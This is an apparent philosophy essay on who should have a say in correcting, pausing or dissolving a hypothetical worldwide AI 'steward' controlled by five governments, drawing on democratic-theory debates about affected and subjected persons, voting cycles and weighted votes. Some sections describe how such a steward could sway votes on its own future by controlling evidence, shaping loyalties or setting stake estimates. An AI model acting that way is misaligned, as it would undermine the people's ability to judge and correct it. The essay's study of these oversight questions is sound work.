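Andrić thinks this is clearly wrong. The Bureaucracians govern themselves, and the Lazylanders are bound by Bureaucracia's code only because they chose to be. The Lazylanders should vote on whether to keep the arrangement, but not on how Bureaucracia runs its roads. So being bound or coerced does not always entitle someone to a say.

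Members of the fishing treaty have consented, as Lazyland did, but the steward differs from Bureaucracia. The Bureaucracians have their own roads, and letting outsiders vote would interfere with their self-government. The steward has no people whose self-government the members could disturb. A correction to how it polices quotas concerns the members and their crews, so Andrić's objection does not defeat the case for giving them a share in it. If the five key states never joined the treaty, the principle gives them no claim. Consent weakens the members' complaint if they can leave, but much less if nobody would buy their fish after they left.

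### Governing without commanding

The infrastructure steward poses a serious difficulty for the principle. In a drought it raises the price of water until a farmer gives up rice and plants millet. It has not ordered her to switch, and she would break no rule by planting rice, though she would go bankrupt. For Beckman, legal rules are standards that people can obey or violate, and a price is not such a standard. He also observes that being subject to the laws of economics gives nobody a claim to take part. But the steward chose this price, and three governments could make it set a different one.

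The steward may coerce its subjects. Abizadeh defines physical force as acting on someone's body or restricting the space in which it can move. By that definition, the steward uses force if it refuses to open a station gate, but not if it issues a water bill. But he adds that other pre-emptive techniques may also be coercive. He describes a coercive act as one that directly removes an option in advance, which fits cutting off a district's electricity and may even fit setting a price that nobody in the district can pay.

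It is hard to decide what counts as coercion. If only physical barriers count, the infrastructure steward subjects hardly anyone, even though it can decide what most people grow, earn and pay. But if a price also coerces whenever it removes an option, then nearly everything that seriously affects people also subjects them, and the all-subjected principle in effect becomes the all-affected principle.

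A defender might look for the coercion in property law instead. Prices direct people only because someone stops those who take without paying, and if the farmer opened the sluice herself, her own country's police would arrest her. She is subject to that country's law and can vote on it, but her vote doesn't affect the price of water, which made her stop growing rice.

The advisory steward is a harder case still, since it need not control anything. Austin, the nineteenth-century jurist whose theory Beckman discusses, defined law as commands, backed by threats, from a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. People habitually obey the advisory steward, but it issues no commands or threats. If a doctor, a mayor and a finance minister all do what the steward recommends, each of them still makes the decision, so the people under the minister are subject to the minister rather than to the steward.

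If people follow the steward's advice of their own free will, it may seem that nobody owes them a say in it. A case from Andrić supports this. A man resolves to copy every decision another man makes, so he will buy a red hat if the other man does, although he would prefer a blue one. The man he copies does not owe him a say in the choice of hat.

But an adviser advises people about their own lives, so keyholders could correct it to change what everyone else did, whereas the man buying a hat is only dressing himself. Suppose three governments secretly altered the steward's goals so that its advice on trade favoured their own exporters. They would be manipulating the finance ministers who followed it, even though nobody coerced them, and manipulation, like coercion, invades independence in Raz's sense. A version of the principle that included everyone who loses independence, and not only those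 who lose it by force or command, could therefore cover a secret correction of the adviser. It would not cover an open one, because ministers who knew about the correction could ignore the advice, at least if they still had people able to work out an alternative.

Advice can also become law without any change to the steward. If a parliament passed an act giving legal force to whatever the steward recommended, each recommendation would bind people as Bureaucracia's code binds the Lazylanders. Andrić argues that a rule is legally binding when another binding rule refers to it. The parliament's voters could still repeal the act, but while it was in force the steward would have subjects in the full legal sense, and correcting its goals would change the law they lived under.

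### Ruled by the steward, or by those who hold its keys

A person can be subject to the steward without being subject to its keyholders, and the reverse is also possible. If the keys could only stop a lawmaking steward for an hour's maintenance, everyone would live under its law, but the keyholders would have very little power over anybody. The infrastructure steward commands no one, but three keyholding governments could threaten to cut off Indonesia's electricity unless it changed its export laws. Indonesians would then be subject to those governments but not to the steward.

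In the five-key illustration, the keys can change any of the steward's goals. If the steward is a lawmaker, then three governments that correct it are arguably ruling everyone else.

1. The steward's law coerces everyone on Earth.
2. A correction to the steward's goals or rules changes what that law requires.
3. Whoever decides what a coercive law requires rules the people under it, even if someone or something else writes it out and enforces it.
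4. So three governments that make such a correction rule everyone on Earth.
5. Everyone is entitled to a say in decisions by which others rule them.
6. So everyone on Earth is entitled to a say in the correction.

People are most likely to resist the premise that deciding what a law requires amounts to ruling. A keyholder could object that his government has never ordered a farmer to do anything. It gives instructions to a machine, the steward, which works out the laws by itself.

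That defence is not enough. A judge's sentence is binding only because another law empowers the judge, and Andrić argues that the sentence still needs an unbroken chain of authorisation back to the people. The same should hold for a law that reaches a farmer through a keyholder's instruction and a machine. Keyholders also control the rules for changing the rules, which Beckman treats as an essential part of any legal system.

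Still, some corrections decide more than others. An order to "give the delta ten more units of water" settles what the law will be, but an order to "care more about future generations" leaves nearly everything to the steward. Governments that give the second kind of order are closer to choosing a ruler than to ruling. This distinction is of limited help to the keyholders, because citizens of a democracy claim the right to choose their rulers.

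A better defence would be that other countries agreed to let five governments hold the keys, as Lazyland agreed to foreign traffic police. In a variation Andrić describes, the Bureaucracians declare without Lazyland's agreement that their traffic code applies there, and send officers to enforce it. He says this is plainly government of one people by another. The five-key arrangement looks like this variation, since nobody asked the states without keys. Even if their governments had once signed an agreement, they would need some way to withdraw. Lazyland can repeal its law and send the police home, but states without keys could not take the keys back.

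The principle also excludes some people, since Goodin and Arrhenius state it as the claim that all and only the people who would be subject to a law should vote on enacting it. They give the example of apartheid South Africa, where only people who were not black could vote on laws that governed only black South Africans. A correction that moves river water from the plain to the delta is similar, because the three governments that make it write rules that will bind nobody in their own countries. Keyholders would have more reason to be careful if they had to live under their own corrections.

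### Ending a government that binds everyone

Dissolution was the simplest case for the all-affected principle, but it is awkward for the all-subjected principle. If a dissolution passes, the steward's laws disappear and nobody comes under a new obligation. Goodin and Arrhenius word the principle so that the voters are the people who would be subject to the new law, and on that wording a repeal without a replacement seems to have no electorate. A pause raises the same puzzle for as long as it lasts.

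The sensible fix is to consider every option on the ballot. If the proposal to dissolve the steward fails, the steward's law will continue to coerce everyone. People should therefore have a say because the vote decides whether they will be subject to that law. Arrhenius revised the all-affected principle in much the same way.

Another solution would base the right to a say on being subject to the institution instead of the particular decision. Andrić considers a version that gives people a say in every decision of a state to whose decisions they are normally subject. Everyone is normally subject to a worldwide lawmaking steward, so everyone would vote on its dissolution. Andrić rejects this version for states because if a federation considered an exceptional law that bound people in every member state but one, citizens of the exempt state would still vote on it. This objection doesn't matter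 for the steward's dissolution, because no part of the world is exempt.

Keyholders may also subject people without acting. Abizadeh thinks that officials who stand ready to use force against lawbreakers already subject them to coercion, even if the officials never use it. By similar reasoning, three governments that could rewrite the steward's law already have some power over everyone. This reasoning is close to a different ideal, freedom as non-domination. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) extends that ideal to whole peoples living under the power of other states or international agencies.

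### Why the principle also reaches across the world

Many people turn to the all-subjected principle to avoid giving everyone a vote on everything. Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that the principle does not avoid this. As Andrić summarises the argument, many states claim authority to make laws that apply to everyone on Earth, so everyone is subject to those laws. Piracy is the traditional example, since any state's courts may try a pirate. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 likewise forbids anyone, anywhere, to give material support to terrorists. If being bound by a law entitles a person to a vote on it, a shopkeeper in Peru should have had a vote on that part of the Act. Goodin remarks in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who use the principle to defend the present franchise tend to abandon the principle when he shows them this.

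Andrić would let the shopkeeper vote, because a state that makes law for foreigners is governing them. The state can avoid this by not making such laws. Under Goodin's possible-effects version of the all-affected principle, it can't, because that version also counts the effects of laws that a state could make but doesn't. Andrić's reply is a good one. Applied to stewards, it means that if a lawmaking steward bound only the people of the five key states, an Indonesian would have no claim under the all-subjected principle to help correct it. She might still have a strong claim under the all-affected principle if the steward drained a sea that her country fishes.

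How far the principle reaches also depends on the logical form of a law, which Goodin and Arrhenius analyse. One example is a law that drivers in Sweden must wear seat belts.

- **Narrow scope:** for every person, if she drives in Sweden, she has a duty to wear a belt. Only people driving in Sweden have the duty.
- **Wide scope:** every person has a duty to wear a belt if she drives in Sweden. Someone who never leaves Lima has this duty too, and fulfils it by staying at home.
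- **Mixed scope:** for every person in Sweden, she has a duty to wear a belt if she drives. Pedestrians in Stockholm have the duty, and people in Lima do not.

The narrow reading gives too few people a vote. Factory owners would vote on a law against polluting rivers because it binds them, but the people who drink the water would not. The wide reading gives everyone in the world a vote on Sweden's seat belt law. Goodin and Arrhenius think the mixed reading comes closest to existing electorates, because it restricts a law to its territory but lets everyone there vote on it.

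A lawmaking steward's territory is the whole Earth, so the mixed reading makes everyone subject to every one of its laws. The territorial test that keeps Peruvians out of Swedish elections would therefore include them in every vote on the steward. Limiting the electorate would require the narrow reading, under which only trawler crews would decide the rules on trawling.

One worry about Abizadeh's border argument is that it would entitle foreigners to vote on domestic laws as well as on borders. He has answered it with a narrow reading of jurisdiction. Inoue (2023), in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, agrees that foreigners should have a say over borders but finds this answer implausible. He proposes two conditions, either of which is enough for inclusion. One corresponds to the narrow reading and the other to a qualified form of the wide one. The dispute matters for a steward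 with a limited territory, but not for one that legislates for the whole Earth, which has no human outsiders.

### Part of the all-affected principle?

The last difficulty is how much subjection is enough. A tourist who spends a weekend in Stockholm must obey Swedish law, but hardly anyone thinks she should vote there if her visit falls on election day. One remedy, which Miller suggested in earlier work, is to include people only when a significant proportion of a state's laws apply to them.

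Goodin and Arrhenius object that counting laws is not enough. A parliament can put the same fifty duties into one statute or into fifty, and a few laws with heavy penalties may matter more to someone than hundreds of others. A sensible threshold would therefore have to consider how deeply the laws bear on a person's life, which they point out means asking how much the laws affect her. They also note that governments do a great deal without making law. Going to war, leaving a treaty or declaring an emergency need not put any citizen under a new legal duty, yet citizens should surely have some control over such decisions. The infrastructure steward does all its governing without making law.

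Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle must be supplemented by the all-affected principle and might best be treated as a subset of it. Being subject to a law would then be one especially important way of being affected.

It seems hard to deny that the all-subjected principle needs a supplement, since the farmer who gave up rice has a claim to be heard about the price of water that no plausible account of subjection explains. But the claim that subjection is only a kind of affectedness is less convincing. Abizadeh describes a happy servant with an enlightened master. The servant has plenty of good options and doesn't wish to leave, though he would suffer corporal punishment if he tried. The arrangement may not make his life go any worse, but he still has a complaint. Billions of contented people could make the same complaint against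 a steward that governed them well but answered to three foreign governments.

Goodin and Arrhenius could reply that everyone has an interest in not living under another's will, so the master does affect the servant. That would save the classification, but we could no longer tell how seriously a correction affects people just by adding up its effects on their water, income and safety. We would first have to ask who had the power to make the correction and whether the people affected had any part in that power.

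## The objection that humanity is not a people

A steward that makes laws for the whole world affects everyone and subjects them to its laws, so both principles give everyone a claim to take part in correcting it. Critics of global democracy reply that billions of people can share a ruler and still be unable to make decisions together. They argue that the members of a demos must trust one another, care somewhat about one another's fate, and expect to keep making decisions together, and that being exposed to the same power doesn't guarantee any of this.

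### Trust, solidarity and stable membership

Miller argued for a view of this kind in an earlier paper, *Democracy's Domain* (2009). *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) reports that he traces disagreements about the demos to a disagreement about why democracy is valuable. Liberal democrats value it mainly for its results and tend to favour the all-affected principle. Radical democrats value it mainly for its own sake and care more about whether a group is able to govern itself. The radical view can be used to argue against a worldwide demos.

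1. Democracy is valuable mainly because it lets people govern themselves together.
2. People can do this only if they sympathise with one another, trust one another, agree on some ethical principles and have stable relationships.
3. Humanity as a whole lacks these qualities.
4. So humanity is not a demos, even when a decision affects every human being.

Song's 2012 argument relies more on what states do.

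1. Democracy consists partly in political equality, and it works well only if citizens feel some solidarity with one another.
2. Political equality needs an institution that secures everyone's rights, and solidarity needs a group whose membership is stable.
3. States provide both. Electorates that changed with each decision, depending on whom it affected or coerced, would provide neither.
4. So the borders of the state should also be the borders of the demos.

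A worldwide steward weakens part of Song's case. An electorate of everyone would have a more stable membership than any state, since nobody could emigrate from it. If the steward secured people's rights better than their governments did, political equality would no longer be much of a reason to limit the electorate to a single state. But voters whose rights depended on the steward might be afraid to vote against it.

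Solidarity is the harder part of the objection. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue that people with an exclusive national identity tend to see international governance as foreign imposition. A Brazilian who felt this way might resent a correction approved by a worldwide majority vote as much as one made by three foreign governments.

But this objection is a poor defence of the five keys, because the citizens of the states that hold them are not one people either. A defender could reply that no democratic body can correct the steward, so we have to pick the least bad undemocratic one. That may be true, but Miller's and Song's premises give no reason to prefer these five governments to any others.

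### Decisions too remote to control

Dahl doubted that democracy could extend beyond the state. He concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". His argument is mostly about popular control.

1. A government is democratic only if its citizens can control what it decides.
2. Controlling its decisions takes some understanding of them and some reason to make the effort.
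3. Citizens already find national politics hard to follow, and foreign policy harder.
4. World politics would be more complicated still, and each person's vote would count for much less.
5. So citizens could not control an international organisation.

Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, takes this worry seriously but notes that national democracies already cope with a version of it. Parties and professional politicians work through the information, and voters accept or reject their conclusions. She sees no reason this couldn't happen globally. Members of the European Parliament have for some time voted by party rather than nationality, and organisations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International already do some of a party's work on global questions.

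Parties could help with a vote on the steward, but they can explain to voters only what their own experts understand. If no expert knows why the steward closed a port, no party can explain the closure. However, people who vote on a correction aren't trying to control the steward from day to day. They might understand fewer than one in a hundred of its decisions and still know whether they are hungrier than they were ten years ago.

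### Members of a common activity

Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, agrees that a democracy needs members but denies that they must be a nation. She bases the right to take part on common activities, meaning institutions or communities organised around shared goals. States are the usual example, but she also includes firms, voluntary associations and cross-border bodies.

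1. People are social beings, and they need opportunities to take part in common activities in order to develop.
2. Some members would dominate the others if they could decide the course of a common activity alone.
3. So all the members have equal rights to decide its course.

This argument does not mention coercion, and it does not start from how decisions affect people. Gould thinks the all-affected principle is a bad foundation for democracy, partly because of the familiar worry that every decision would need a new electorate, and partly because people would lose their equal standing as members. She keeps the principle as a supplement that protects outsiders. She thinks people are entitled to "democratic input" if a decision would seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. This could be a hearing, or full participation if the decision is likely to affect them more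 than it affects the people making it. Decision makers have to hear what outsiders need from the outsiders themselves, not just imagine it.

A steward may or may not count as a common activity. If humanity set one up to prevent pandemics, everyone is plausibly a member and should have an equal share in correcting it. But if five governments built it for their own purposes and then extended its rule to everyone else, the common activities criterion alone would let them claim to be its only members. Their case would be strongest if they had consulted nobody, which can't be right. Gould's supplement mostly fixes this. A farmer in the delta whose water supply depends on a correction has more at stake than anyone in Paris, so she could claim full participation even as an outsider. When the keyholders have behaved worst, then, outsiders' claim to a say rests largely on the all-affected principle.

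### Four readings of a slogan

Sceptics often sum up their view as "no global demos, no global democracy". Valentini finds four claims in this slogan and separates them by asking what makes an ideal worth pursuing. The ideal must be desirable, we must have reason to hope that people can achieve or approximate it, and reaching it must not do too much moral damage.

| Global democracy is... | because... | Valentini's reply |
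|---|---|---|
| undesirable | no decisions apply to everyone | Some do, including those on climate change, border controls and international property rules |
| infeasible now | people lack the necessary trust and shared principles | True, but it can still be worth pursuing |
| infeasible for good | solidarity, agreement or understanding can't stretch that far | Nobody has shown this |
| too costly to reach | only a struggle against a world despot would create a people | Other routes are possible |

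The claim that no decisions apply to everyone fails for a steward that governs the whole world. The claim about present feasibility is more serious. Valentini imagines a democratic climate organisation that votes to make polluters pay, and as a result requires the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She thinks such a vote is almost unthinkable today, and that the United States would probably refuse to comply. A correction is an instruction to the steward, so if the steward obeys it, the vote takes effect whether or not the losing governments cooperate. But Americans who thought the vote illegitimate would still have no more reason to accept it.

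Valentini is more confident that a worldwide demos could one day be possible. Most democracies are already too large for citizens to feel strong solidarity with all the others, so they must rely on something weaker. Solidarity can also cross borders, since an unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a rich Spanish banker. Canada and India show that democracies can be stable without a single national culture, though she admits both are far smaller than the world. She also compares global democracy to the abolition of slavery. When slavery was a dominant practice, nobody could have proved that a society without it was feasible, but giving up on abolition for that reason would have been a mistake.

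I find her reply convincing as a defence of a distant ideal, but a steward creates a problem that she did not have to face. Somebody must control it from the day it starts work, and saying that humanity is not ready yet doesn't settle who. If a few governments have control first because humanity isn't ready, they need a duty to help it become ready and a date for giving up their exclusive control. Otherwise they will decide for themselves when they are no longer needed.

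### What a group needs in order to act

Valentini borrows a distinction from List and Koenig-Archibugi between who ought to be in a demos and what lets a group function as one. List and Koenig-Archibugi think the debate has concentrated too much on membership. They define a demos as a collection of individuals, picked out by an appropriate membership rule, who could be organised democratically to function as a state-like agent. An agent, in their thin sense, has beliefs and preferences and acts on them. Strangers sharing an underground carriage are not an agent, though they could become one by organising themselves. The population of a stable democracy easily meets this definition of a demos, but Yugoslavia's population did not while the country was breaking up.

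The test has two practical conditions. External coherence means that a suitable democratic criterion, such as majority preference, gives the group consistent preferences. Internal cohesion means members agree enough to accept collective decisions and carry them out. They may need to agree on a few fundamentals, such as basic rights, but on most questions they only need "meta-agreement", a shared view of what the question is about. Two people who disagree about how high taxes should be have meta-agreement if both think the issue is how much to redistribute.

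Correcting a steward may not require even this much. People who only have to decide whether to pause a steward don't need to be able to run a state, and List and Koenig-Archibugi allow for a demos that exists for a single issue. Terry Macdonald argues in *Democratizing global ‘bodies politic’* that the boundaries of a democratic unit should depend on the scope of its public power as well as its population, and Miller now includes scope among his three variables.

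General lawmaking requires people to pay for strangers' schools and pensions year after year, which is easier if they expect the strangers to do the same for them. A vote on whether to pause the steward requires much less, because voters only have to understand the question, believe the count and put up with the result. Some amendments require more, since a vote to move water from the plain to the delta is ordinary redistribution, even if it happens only once. Because votes on the steward are rare, people who lose one might wait decades for another chance, rather than the few years between national elections. So a rare decision on a single question probably needs less solidarity than lawmaking does, but more trust in the procedure.

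### Two options or three

Even a deeply divided humanity would have a coherent preference on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to correct the steward, because either one option has more support or the two tie. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions: it gives a result for every combination of votes, counts voters equally, treats the options alike, and lets a voter's shift toward an option break a tie in its favor and never count against it.

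Coherence is not guaranteed once there are three options. List and Koenig-Archibugi illustrate this with climate policy, and the same pattern can arise with a steward. Suppose the world's voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Amend | Leave alone |
| B | Amend | Leave alone | Pause |
| C | Leave alone | Pause | Amend |

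Each ranking makes sense. People in group A fear the steward and want it stopped, or at least changed. Those in group B think its goals are wrong but depend on it too much to risk a pause. Group C is content with the steward but, if forced to choose, would prefer a pause to a lasting change in its goals.

Two thirds of the voters prefer pausing the steward to amending it (groups A and C), two thirds prefer amending it to leaving it alone (groups A and B), and two thirds prefer leaving it alone to pausing it (groups B and C). Whichever option the world chooses, two thirds of the voters would have preferred the same alternative.

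In a series of paired votes, the order of the votes determines the result. If voters first choose between pausing and amending, pausing wins and then loses to leaving the steward alone. If they first choose between amending and leaving it alone, pausing wins in the end. If they first choose between leaving it alone and pausing, amending wins in the end. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

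The cycle arises because the groups see the question differently. Suppose they all came to see it as a question of how much to disrupt the steward's work, with leaving it alone at one end, amending it in the middle and pausing it at the other end. Group C would then prefer amending to pausing, and amending would beat each of the other options by two to one. These preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each voter has a favourite place on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved that single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle and that the median voter's favourite wins. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest measuring a group's meta-agreement roughly by the largest share of its members whose preferences fit a single line. In the table, that share is two thirds.

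Cycles are a real difficulty but probably an uncommon one. Even if all six possible rankings were equally likely, a very large electorate would produce a cycle among three options only about 9 per cent of the time. List and Koenig-Archibugi report that studies of real preferences have found surprisingly few cycles, though none of the studies they knew of covered preferences across borders.

List and Koenig-Archibugi use the creation of the International Criminal Court as their example. In the mid-1990s, one group of governments wanted a strong, independent court, another wanted a court under the control of the UN Security Council, and a third wanted a weak court or none. List and Koenig-Archibugi infer from each group's arguments how it ranked the options, and these rankings could have produced a cycle if the governments had voted early. After three years of meetings, in which campaigners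 and legal experts also took part, 120 governments voted for a strong court in July 1998, 7 voted against and 21 abstained.

Scholars of the negotiations credit much of this to persuasion, although the conference chair also assembled the final package and made some concessions. The case suggests that discussion can bring a divided world closer to agreement, at least when governments speak for their peoples. List and Koenig-Archibugi admit that this assumption is questionable. The case is less encouraging about keyholders, because China and the United States were among the seven. And a steward that had started to do serious harm might not leave people three years to talk.

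### Would a common ruler create a people?

Valentini's fourth reading, which she bases on remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, holds that peoples form by struggling against a despotic central power. Humanity would then need a world despot before it could become a demos, which nobody should want. She replies that people might come together for other reasons. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, for example, argues that communities have regularly formed a common government because they endangered one another.

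With a steward, the central power already exists, so the risk that worried Nagel's followers has already been taken. The question is whether living under it would make people feel that they belonged together. A brutal steward might well unite people against it, but a good one would give them little to unite against and could even pull them apart. When it raises the price of water on the plain to save the delta's harvest, people on the plain may blame people in the delta. If it also settles their quarrels for them, they will get less practice at compromise than neighbours who have to settle their own.

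The philosopher Will Kymlicka, whom List and Koenig-Archibugi quote, thinks a "community of fate" depends on how people respond to the forces acting on them. They belong to one if they care about each other's fate and want to share it. Goodin answers that whom we happen to feel attached to is morally arbitrary, and that a shared history matters because it ties people's interests together. Both seem right, but about different things. A delta farmer still has a claim to a say even if nobody on the plain likes her, but their indifference may mean that her say has very little effect.

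Being subject to the same steward therefore gives people a reason to become a demos but does not make them one. They would also need institutions for acting together, such as parties that campaign across borders and regular assemblies to discuss the steward's record. Keyholders could order the steward to encourage all this, perhaps through schools. But the steward would then be shaping the loyalties of the people who are supposed to judge it, which would give it unusual influence over their judgment.

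### Judging the steward on its own evidence

Dahl's list of the institutions that democracy needs includes sources of information that are not controlled by the government or any other single group trying to influence political beliefs. Citizens must have a right to look for such sources, and the sources must also exist and be protected by law.

A steward could fail this test without lying. Suppose it runs the hospitals, compiles the death statistics and answers most people's questions about politics. Before a vote on whether to pause it, it reports that its quarantine saved ten million lives. The figure might be correct, but it depends on what would have happened without the quarantine, which nobody can observe and perhaps only the steward can estimate. The steward could also choose which of its failures to mention first. Voters who heard all this only from the steward would be judging it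 solely on evidence it supplied.

If the steward persuaded everyone to see each question on the steward's terms, preferences would be perfectly single-peaked and majorities would never cycle, so List and Koenig-Archibugi's two measures would not detect the problem. Their full definition of a demos does better because it requires democratic organisation. The conditions for that, which they take from Dahl, include real opportunities to develop an informed view, and a public that knows only what the steward tells it doesn't have those opportunities.

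With planning, people could keep some independence from the steward by running their own river gauges and death registers, training statisticians who never work for it, and using advisory AI systems that it neither built nor controls. These measures would work better for checking plain facts, such as how much water reached the delta, than for judging what a different policy would have achieved, though voters could at least see from rival estimates where the uncertainty lay.

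None of this is a reason to leave correction to five governments. Their ministers would rely on the same reports as everyone else, and a few dozen officials are easier to mislead than several billion people who can see local conditions for themselves. But if the steward controls what the public knows, giving everyone a vote adds less independent judgement than one would expect from the number of voters.

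### Permanent minorities

The worry that seems hardest to answer is about permanent minorities. Suppose group B in the voting example grows to 55 per cent of the world's voters. The cycle disappears and the majority becomes consistent, because its preferences are simply group B's. List and Koenig-Archibugi use a change of this kind to show that a consistent majority need not be a cohesive group, since the world is as divided as before. If people vote the same way on later questions, the members of groups A and C will have no influence on the results, even though their votes count equally.

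In the river example, if everyone votes for more water for their own region, the plain will outvote the delta every time, however bad the delta's harvests are. This can happen without malice. People in rich cities might sincerely believe that the steward's schools are good for the children of nomadic herders, and vote every time to keep them over the herders' objections.

Being in a minority is not enough to create the problem. Every nation is a minority of the world, and even India and China together have only a little over a third of its people. Losing is tolerable when coalitions shift, because today's losers can expect to win later. Rare votes weaken that expectation. Suppose a correction comes up for a vote once a decade, so that a person votes on five in fifty years, and the result is always close. Even if coalitions formed entirely by chance, about one person in 32 would lose all five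 votes. Those people could not have known this beforehand, whereas members of a permanent minority know from the start that they will lose every time.

Miller and Song are most persuasive here. A majority that felt some solidarity with the delta would let it win occasionally, or would not push its advantage as far as the rules allowed. Voting rules can only partly replace that restraint. Requiring two thirds of the vote for a correction would make minorities that were content with the steward safer, but it would also make it harder for minorities the steward was harming to get a change. Guaranteed rights, such as a minimum supply of water, would help the delta more if a court could enforce them against both the steward and the majority. Keeping the five keys wouldn't help, because it would leave three quarters of humanity in the position of a permanent minority, without even a vote.

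The remaining option is to give the majority less to decide. List and Koenig-Archibugi point out that when the people affected by a decision feel no common bond, we can try to build one or limit the decision's effects. Building a bond could take generations. Until then, people who expect to lose every vote have good reason to want a steward with a small remit, even if a more powerful one would govern everyone else better.

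## Equal votes, votes by stake, or a right to object

The nomadic herders have standing and an equal vote on the steward's schools, but they lose every time. They might fairly ask for votes that count for more when their own children are at issue, or for a right to raise objections that somebody has to answer.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the options make to her interests, meaning her flourishing, not just her money or how strongly she feels. People with no stake get no vote, and if only one person has a stake, as in the choice of what she believes, she decides alone. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in national elections.

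Suppose 400 people vote on pausing the steward for a year. A hundred of them depend on it for water, power and medicine, and each would lose 4 units of well-being during the pause. The other 300 find its rules a nuisance and would each gain 1 unit.

| Group | People | Stake each | Equal votes | Votes by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on the steward, against the pause | 100 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
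| Everyone else, for the pause | 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

With equal votes the pause passes by three to one, and with votes by stake it fails by 400 to 300. The pause would cause losses of 400 units and gains of 300, so the weighted vote leads to the better option overall. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this result follows from weighting votes by stake.

1. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that can count a gain for more when it goes to someone worse off.
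2. In a choice between x and y, give each person a weight equal to the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)).
3. If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests, x wins when the people who do better under x have more total weight than the people who do better under y.
4. That happens exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over everyone is greater than the sum of f(I(y)).

Because totals can't form a cycle, this would also end the cycle between pausing the steward, amending it and leaving it alone. But it requires a separate set of weights for each pair of options, because someone might have a stake of 4 in a pause and hardly any in an amendment.

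Knowing people's stakes does not remove the need for a vote, because we can know how much a choice matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers. For example, we may know that herders depend on the steward's wells but not whether they want the wells moved.

The weight of each vote depends heavily on the function f. The square root, for example, favours the worse off. If the hundred dependants are poor and would fall from 5 units to 1, while the others would rise from 20 to 21, each dependant's vote weighs about eleven times as much as anyone else's. If the dependants are rich factory owners who would fall from 100 to 96, while the others would rise from 4 to 5, each dependant's vote weighs slightly less than anyone else's, and the pause passes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice.

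In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) also want votes weighted in proportion to effects, but they reject this adjustment. They think the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her, because the purpose of having a say is to be an author of one's own life. Yet when they answer the worry that rich people would get more votes, they suggest that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, which brings back much of the adjustment.

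### When equal votes are fair

Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* argues that a democratic assembly should give people equal votes because this publicly treats them as equals. On his view, an equal say is fair only if people have roughly equal stakes in the whole set of issues the assembly decides. People in a modern state usually do, since nearly all their basic interests depend on the same institutions. *Global Democracy* (2019), a textbook case study from Oxford University Press, applies this condition to a worldwide assembly of about 6,500 representatives. People across the world don't have roughly equal stakes. World trade, for example, makes up 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and 60 to 70 per cent of others, so equal votes on trade would treat people unfairly.

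A steward with a broad remit could make countries' stakes more equal. A landlocked country and a fishing island have very different stakes in a steward that runs only fisheries, but their stakes would move closer together if it also ran their courts, hospitals and power grids. The case for equal votes therefore gets stronger as the steward's remit grows. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) thinks trying to create a world federal state would be self-defeating even in the next couple of hundred years, mainly because of the information it would need. A steward might supply that information much sooner.

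However, equal total stakes do not make every vote fair. Suppose the 400 people vote on four corrections in turn, and each correction takes 4 units from a different hundred people and gives everyone else 1. Everyone has the same total stake, 7 units, so Christiano's condition holds. With equal votes, each correction passes by 300 to 100. Each person gains 3 units in total and loses 4, so everyone ends up worse off than if all four had failed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this the paradox of the referenda. In a parliament the four groups would probably notice and trade votes, but people who vote on the steward once a decade could hardly make such a bargain, so equal votes are safer in a standing assembly than in a series of referendums.

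Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose a different remedy, which Angell and Huseby discuss and reject. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as she likes. If each of the 400 people has four votes to spread over the four corrections, each will probably put all four against the one that would hurt her, and all the corrections will fail. This scheme doesn't require anyone to measure stakes, but it does little for people who depend on the steward for everything. If all four corrections threaten the same hundred people, they must spread their votes across all four and will lose each vote 300 to 100.

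### Who measures the stakes

The result of the vote on the pause depends on whether each dependant's stake is more than 3. If an assessor put it at 2.9, the pause would pass by 300 to 290. Because a real steward runs the wells and the hospitals, the best estimates of how much people rely on it would come from the steward, which would in effect set the weights in a vote on its own future.

Weighting votes by stake could protect the steward too well, even if the weights were accurate. People who rely on the steward more would have more votes, and most people who would suffer from a pause would vote against one. Growing dependence alone could therefore make the steward harder to pause. People it was harming would also have heavily weighted votes, but they might not know what was causing the harm.

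Brighouse and Fleurbaey require only that power rise with stakes, not that it be exactly proportional, so cruder methods are acceptable. People could agree in advance on two or three bands of stakes, based on facts that someone other than the steward can check, such as the share of a household's water that the steward supplies. Low turnout among people with less at stake can also give more power to those with more at stake, though nobody should rely on it. If fewer than a third of the 300 vote on the pause and all hundred dependants do, the dependants win even with equal votes.

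Weighting votes by stake suits a correction that affects only one river, because a hydrologist can roughly tell who depends on the water. Equal votes are a more sensible default for deciding whether to dissolve the steward. Nearly everyone would have a very large stake in that decision, and any ranking of those stakes would rest on guesses about a world without the steward.

### Doing without a general principle

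Valentini doubts that any single principle can settle who should decide. She sees democracy as a set of institutions justified by other values, such as equality, stability and respect for rights, rather than as an ultimate value. Which distribution of power those values support depends on the practice and the circumstances.

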